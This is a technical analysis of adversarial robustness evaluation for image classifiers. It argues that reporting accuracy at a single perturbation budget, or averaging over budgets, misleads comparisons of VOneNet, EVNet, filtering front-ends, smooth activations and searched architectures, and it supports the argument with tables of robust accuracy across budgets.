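For each image, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, with r = 0 if the network already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with r > ε. Suppose five images have r values of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255, 20% at 16/255, and zero from 20/255 upwards. The area under the curve of accuracy against ε equals the average of r, which is 7.2/255 in this example.

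A model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed to find some adversarial examples that exist at the larger budget.

The accuracy of any useful classifier must fall to zero as the budget grows, so a measured curve that never reaches zero is a warning sign of gradient masking. Take two images with different labels whose colour values differ by at most d. With a budget of d/2, an attacker can turn either image into the one halfway between them. The network can give that image only one label, so the attack succeeds on at least one of the two originals. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and only a network that gives every image the same label keeps any accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that network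 would score 10% at every budget.

### Why a single budget can mislead

MadryLab's *robustness* library (2019) comes with several trained networks and their accuracy at different budgets. Two are ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet, one at 4/255 and the other at 8/255. The table gives their accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Test budget (L∞) | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
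| 0 (clean images) | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| 4/255 | 33.4% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| 16/255 | 1.4% | 4.8% |

The two networks look equally robust at 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet. But the first is 14.5 points more accurate on clean images, and the second is 6.8 points more accurate at 8/255. Their accuracy curves cross just above 4/255, so a leaderboard would show them tied at 4/255 but rank the second clearly higher at 8/255.

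This matters for comparing architectures because a new component can also trade accuracy at one budget for accuracy at another. If it lowers clean accuracy but makes accuracy fall more slowly as the budget grows, its designers can report a loss or a gain depending on which budget they test.

### When a perturbation changes what people see

Robust accuracy counts an image as an error whenever the network's prediction differs from the original label. This makes sense only while that label is still correct, and at large budgets an attacker can sometimes change what object the image shows.

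An L∞ attacker can raise every pixel value in an object by ε and lower every value around it by ε, which changes the contrast between them by 2ε. The attacker can therefore erase any flat shape whose contrast with its background is at most 2ε, or draw a new shape with up to that much contrast on a plain background. This limit is 2 brightness levels at a budget of 1/255, 8 at 4/255, 16 at 8/255, and 32 at 16/255, which is about an eighth of the full range. At 8/255, for example, the attacker can make a grey bird with a value of 120 vanish into a sky with a value of 135.

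The limit therefore depends on the image. A black cat on a white sofa would remain recognisable at 16/255, but the grey bird would not. The limit also depends on where the changes fall. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) argues that people rely on some features more than others to recognise objects, so they may overlook even a strong perturbation to features that matter little to them.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images become invalid at 8/255. That share would be higher at 16/255, so the highest accuracy one could reasonably expect is lower. A network that kept its original answers on many more images than that would be ignoring changes that people can see.

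Some budgets are too small to matter in many settings. Dapello and colleagues describe their weakest attacks, which include the L∞ budget of 1/1020, as well below what people can perceive. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round away a perturbation that small, so the attack works only against systems that accept unrounded pixel values.

### The budgets that researchers used

The table lists the L∞ budgets in the main comparisons for each approach. "None" means that the network had no adversarial training.

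| Approach | Dataset | Training budget | Test budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth activations (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Low-curvature activations (Singla and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Tuned maximum curvature (Yu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Searched networks, including AdvRush and ARNAS | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| NAS-RobBench-201 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3/255, 8/255 |
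| VOneNet | ImageNet | None | 1/1020, 1/255 |
| EVNet | ImageNet | None | 1/1020, 1/255, 4/255, 16/255 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-10 | None in most versions | 8/255 |
| Noise and bilateral filter | CIFAR-10 | None | About 1/255 to 25/255 |
| Noise and bilateral filter with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Up to about 25/255 |

Budgets for different datasets are not directly comparable, especially in the L2 norm. An L2 budget of 0.5 can change every value in a CIFAR image by 2.3/255, but every value in a 224×224 ImageNet image by only 0.33/255, because the larger image has 49 times as many values.

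### VOneNet's adversarially trained rival

Dapello and colleagues chose their weakest test budgets to reveal differences between ordinary networks, which lose almost all their accuracy at larger budgets. That was sensible for studying how robustness correlates with resemblance to V1. But they used similarly small budgets to compare VOneNet with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, four times the largest L∞ budget in the test.

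A network trained for a large perturbation budget is less accurate at small budgets than one trained for them. Among MadryLab's CIFAR-10 networks, tested at an L2 budget of 0.25, the one trained at 0.25 scored 81.2%, while the one trained at 1.0, four times the test budget, scored 75.5%. The adversarially trained network tested alongside VOneNet may have had a similar disadvantage, but it averaged 52.3% under attack, compared with VOneNet's 51.1%. If it had been trained at 1/255, it would probably have had a larger lead under attack and a clean accuracy above 62.4%, which would have reduced VOneNet's advantage on unaltered images.

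Dapello and colleagues object that adversarially trained models do worse against kinds of attack they were not trained on. A front-end that does not depend on a particular training attack has an advantage here, but that advantage has to be weighed against how quickly VOneNet's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows.

### VOneNet and EVNet at each budget

Piper and colleagues also tested their EVNet at larger budgets, alongside an undefended ResNet-50 and a slightly modified VOneNet. They report only an average for the adversarially trained network they compared it with. They cite MadryLab's library as the source of that network, and its clean accuracy matches that of MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, so the last column of the table uses MadryLab's results for that ResNet-50.

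| L∞ budget | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% | 62.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% | – |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% | – |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 33.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The front-ends improve on ResNet-50 by almost 40 points at 1/1020 and by 30 to 38 points at 1/255. Most of the gain is gone at 4/255, where the EVNet classifies 3.0% of images correctly and the adversarially trained network classifies 33.4%. Piper and colleagues ran their attacks with 64 steps on 5,000 images, while MadryLab used 100 steps with a somewhat larger total step length, but these differences are far too small to explain a gap of 30 points.

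MadryLab did not test at the two smallest budgets, but its network's accuracy there must lie between 33.4% and 62.4%. A straight line between those points gives about 61% at 1/1020 and 55% at 1/255. If this is roughly right, the EVNet is slightly ahead at 1/1020 and well behind by 1/255, so its L∞ advantage over adversarial training is limited to perturbations smaller than one brightness level.

EVNet's advantage over VOneNet also depends on the budget. EVNet is 2.5 points less accurate on clean images, level at 1/1020, 8.4 points ahead at 1/255 and 1.8 points ahead at 4/255. The extra subcortical stages make accuracy fall more slowly as the budget grows, which helps most at 1/255. The ablations used only the two weakest budgets in each norm, so they do not show which parts of the model would matter at 4/255.

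The undefended ResNet-50's accuracy of 0.2% at both 4/255 and 16/255 is odd, because an unprotected network should have misclassified the remaining ten or so of the 5,000 images too. The attack may have had no usable gradient on a few images that the network classified with extreme confidence. Even a simple network's accuracy may therefore not quite reach zero if the evaluation relies on one type of attack.

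### How an average over budgets hides the difference

Piper and colleagues summarise robustness to attack as an average over twelve tests, four budgets in each of three norms. The EVNet averages 28.3% and the adversarially trained network 31.3%, a difference of only 3 points. These averages do not show that one of the networks has almost no accuracy at 4/255.

The table separates the EVNet's results into the two weakest and two strongest budgets in each norm.

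| Norm | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 62.7% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 65.1% | 48.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| L1 | 64.0% | 44.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

The EVNet averages 53.8% against the six weakest attacks and 2.7% against the six strongest, so about 95% of its total score comes from the weaker half of the tests.

A rough calculation gives the same breakdown for the adversarially trained network. Dapello and colleagues measured 52.3% accuracy for that type of network over the same six weak budgets. If this figure also holds in Piper and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the six strong attacks must average about 10.3% to produce the overall 31.3%. The EVNet would then be 1.5 points ahead on weak attacks and more than 7 points behind on strong ones. This estimate is imprecise because it combines results from two papers, but it fits the pattern in the L∞ results.

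The spacing of the budgets adds to the problem because each L∞ budget is four times the previous one, so the two smallest cover only a sixteenth of the range up to 16/255 but receive half the weight. The area under the curve avoids this bias. Joining the measured L∞ points with straight lines gives an average r of about 1.1/255 for VOneNet, 1.4/255 for the EVNet and 3.4/255 for the adversarially trained network. By this measure, an attacker has to change an image about two and a half times as much to fool the adversarially trained network as to fool the EVNet, even though the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 8 points lower.

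The L2 results show the same pattern. The EVNet has at most 7.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.4. The exact figure is uncertain because Piper and colleagues' results table gives the budgets as 0.15, 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6, while their text gives the last two as 1.2 and 2.4. The text is probably wrong, since the table's values match the fourfold steps in the other norms. A ResNet-50 that MadryLab trained on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 3.0 scored 43.0% at 2.0 and 35.1% at 3.0. Its clean accuracy was only 57.9%, so the EVNet is still the better choice if perturbations will always be tiny.

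The EVNet trained with PRIME augmentation averages 30.7% under attack, nearly equal to the adversarially trained network's 31.3%. Piper and colleagues do not break this average down by perturbation budget, so it is not evidence that the two are similarly robust at 4/255.

### Noise and filtering beyond 8/255

By contrast, the noise-and-filter front-end's advantage over the same network without it grew with the perturbation budget under standard attacks, particularly in the L2 norm, which the training attack did not use. Stalder and colleagues combined the front-end with adversarial training at 8/255 and tested the networks at L∞ budgets up to 0.1 (about 25/255) and L2 budgets up to 1.7, more than three times the customary 0.5.

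A genuine advantage can grow with the perturbation budget. If a filter shrank every perturbation to 80% of its size, a model's accuracy at 16/255 would equal its unfiltered accuracy at 12.8/255. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, trained at 8/255, scored 87.0% on clean images, 53.3% at 8/255 and 17.6% at 16/255. By linear interpolation, the filter would add about 7 percentage points at 8/255 and 14 at 16/255. The gain would eventually shrink, because accuracy must fall to zero with or without the filter.

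Masked gradients can produce the same pattern. A larger budget helps an attack only if its gradients guide it toward inputs the network misclassifies. An attack on the plain network keeps improving as the budget grows, but an attack on the filtered network may not, so the gap can widen even if the two networks are equally robust. The attack settings make this more likely, because the standard L∞ and L2 attacks took only ten steps, with a single noisy gradient at each, and larger budgets usually require more steps.

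Stalder and colleagues therefore looked at the results from TABPDA, their attack tailored to the front-end. The front-end still improved accuracy, but the improvement did not grow noticeably at larger budgets. They suspect that the extra gain under the other attacks comes from the filter's gradient masking, and that the remaining gain is real.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because TABPDA is not always the stronger attack. On Imagenet10, TABPDA reduced the accuracy of a network with noise and filtering to 39.0%, while EoT reduced it to 37.1%. TABPDA reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 16.1%, and EoT reduced it to 11.5%. A weaker attack on the undefended network raises the baseline, which makes the front-end's advantage look smaller. The lack of a gap on CIFAR-10 could therefore come partly from TABPDA being weaker against the undefended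 network rather than stronger against the filtered one.

A fairer comparison would use the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved against each network at each budget. Attacks above 8/255 would also need more steps and more gradient samples. Until someone runs these tests, it is unproven that the advantage grows with the budget. The L2 result is even less certain, because TABPDA used only the L∞ norm and no tailored attack tested the front-end's L2 robustness.

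### Smooth activations at other budgets

None of the main comparisons of smooth activation functions tested perturbations larger than the training budget. Yu and colleagues found that a maximum curvature of 4 to 10 was best at 8/255, but it is unknown whether that range would still be best at 4/255 or 16/255.

The best value may change at larger budgets, because curvature accounts for more of the possible increase in loss. In a second-order approximation of the loss around an input, a gradient of length g can raise the loss by g·ε under an L2 budget of ε, and curvature of at most ν can add up to ½·ν·ε². If g = 1 and ν = 4, a budget of 0.1 gives 0.10 from the slope and 0.02 from curvature. A budget of 0.2 gives 0.20 and 0.08, so curvature's share rises from 17% to 29%.

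Lower activation curvature might therefore help more as the budget grows. But Yu and colleagues explain their best range through the weight loss landscape instead, and larger perturbations also change the errors and weights that shape that landscape. The two effects could oppose each other, so the calculation justifies running the experiment but doesn't predict its result.

### Searching with several budgets

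Most of the searched networks also have results only at the budget used in training. NAS-RobBench-201 tests its networks at 3/255 as well as 8/255, but it trained them at 8/255, so the extra results are at a smaller budget. The main comparison between ARNAS, AdvRush and other searched networks gives no accuracy at budgets above 8/255. Their ranking could change at larger budgets, as the ranking of MadryLab's two ImageNet networks does.

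A search can take this into account by scoring candidates at several budgets, as WsrNAS does. One simple objective is a weighted sum,

w₁·L(ε₁) + w₂·L(ε₂) + … + wₖ·L(εₖ),

where L(ε) is the validation loss under attack at budget ε and the weights w reflect how much each budget matters. This avoids choosing a network that happens to do well at a single point, but the designer still has to decide which budgets to include.

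The choice of budgets can change which network a search selects, as MadryLab's two ImageNet networks show if the search maximizes average accuracy instead of using loss. With equal weights, the network trained at 4/255 has the higher average over clean images and 4/255 attacks (47.9% to 40.5%), while the other has the higher average over 4/255 and 8/255 attacks (26.3% to 23.1%). These networks differ in training rather than architecture, but an architecture search would face the same choice between candidates whose accuracy curves cross. Including several budgets in a search therefore does not guarantee greater robustness at the one a defender cares about.

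### Training for larger budgets

The most direct way to improve accuracy at a larger budget is to train at that budget. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 results show the tradeoff most clearly, because the three networks in the table have the same architecture and differ only in the L2 budget of the training attack.

| L2 test budget | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 92.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
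| 0.25 | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| 1.0 | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

Doubling the training budget from 0.5 to 1.0 raises accuracy by 12.4 points at a test budget of 1.0 and lowers it by 9.2 points on clean images. A moderate increase can sacrifice little accuracy, since the network trained at 0.5 beats the one trained at 0.25 even at a test budget of 0.25. MadryLab did not tune the training settings for these networks and expects tuning to add a few points, so small differences, such as the one between these two networks at 0.25, are weak evidence.

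At twice their training budget, the networks keep between 18% and 62% accuracy. In the L∞ norm, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 still scores 17.6% at 16/255. VOneNet and the EVNet lose nearly all their accuracy between 1/255 and 4/255.

None of the architectural comparisons in the table of budgets includes adversarial training at 16/255. The L2 results suggest that such training would raise accuracy at 16/255 above 17.6% and lower clean accuracy, but they don't show whether smooth activations, searched cells or a front-end would help more or less than they do at 8/255. Training at 16/255 can also teach the network to give answers that the image no longer supports, because it is still trained to answer "bird" when the attack has erased the grey bird. An architecture that learned to do this well would score higher on the benchmark without its vision becoming any more like a person's.
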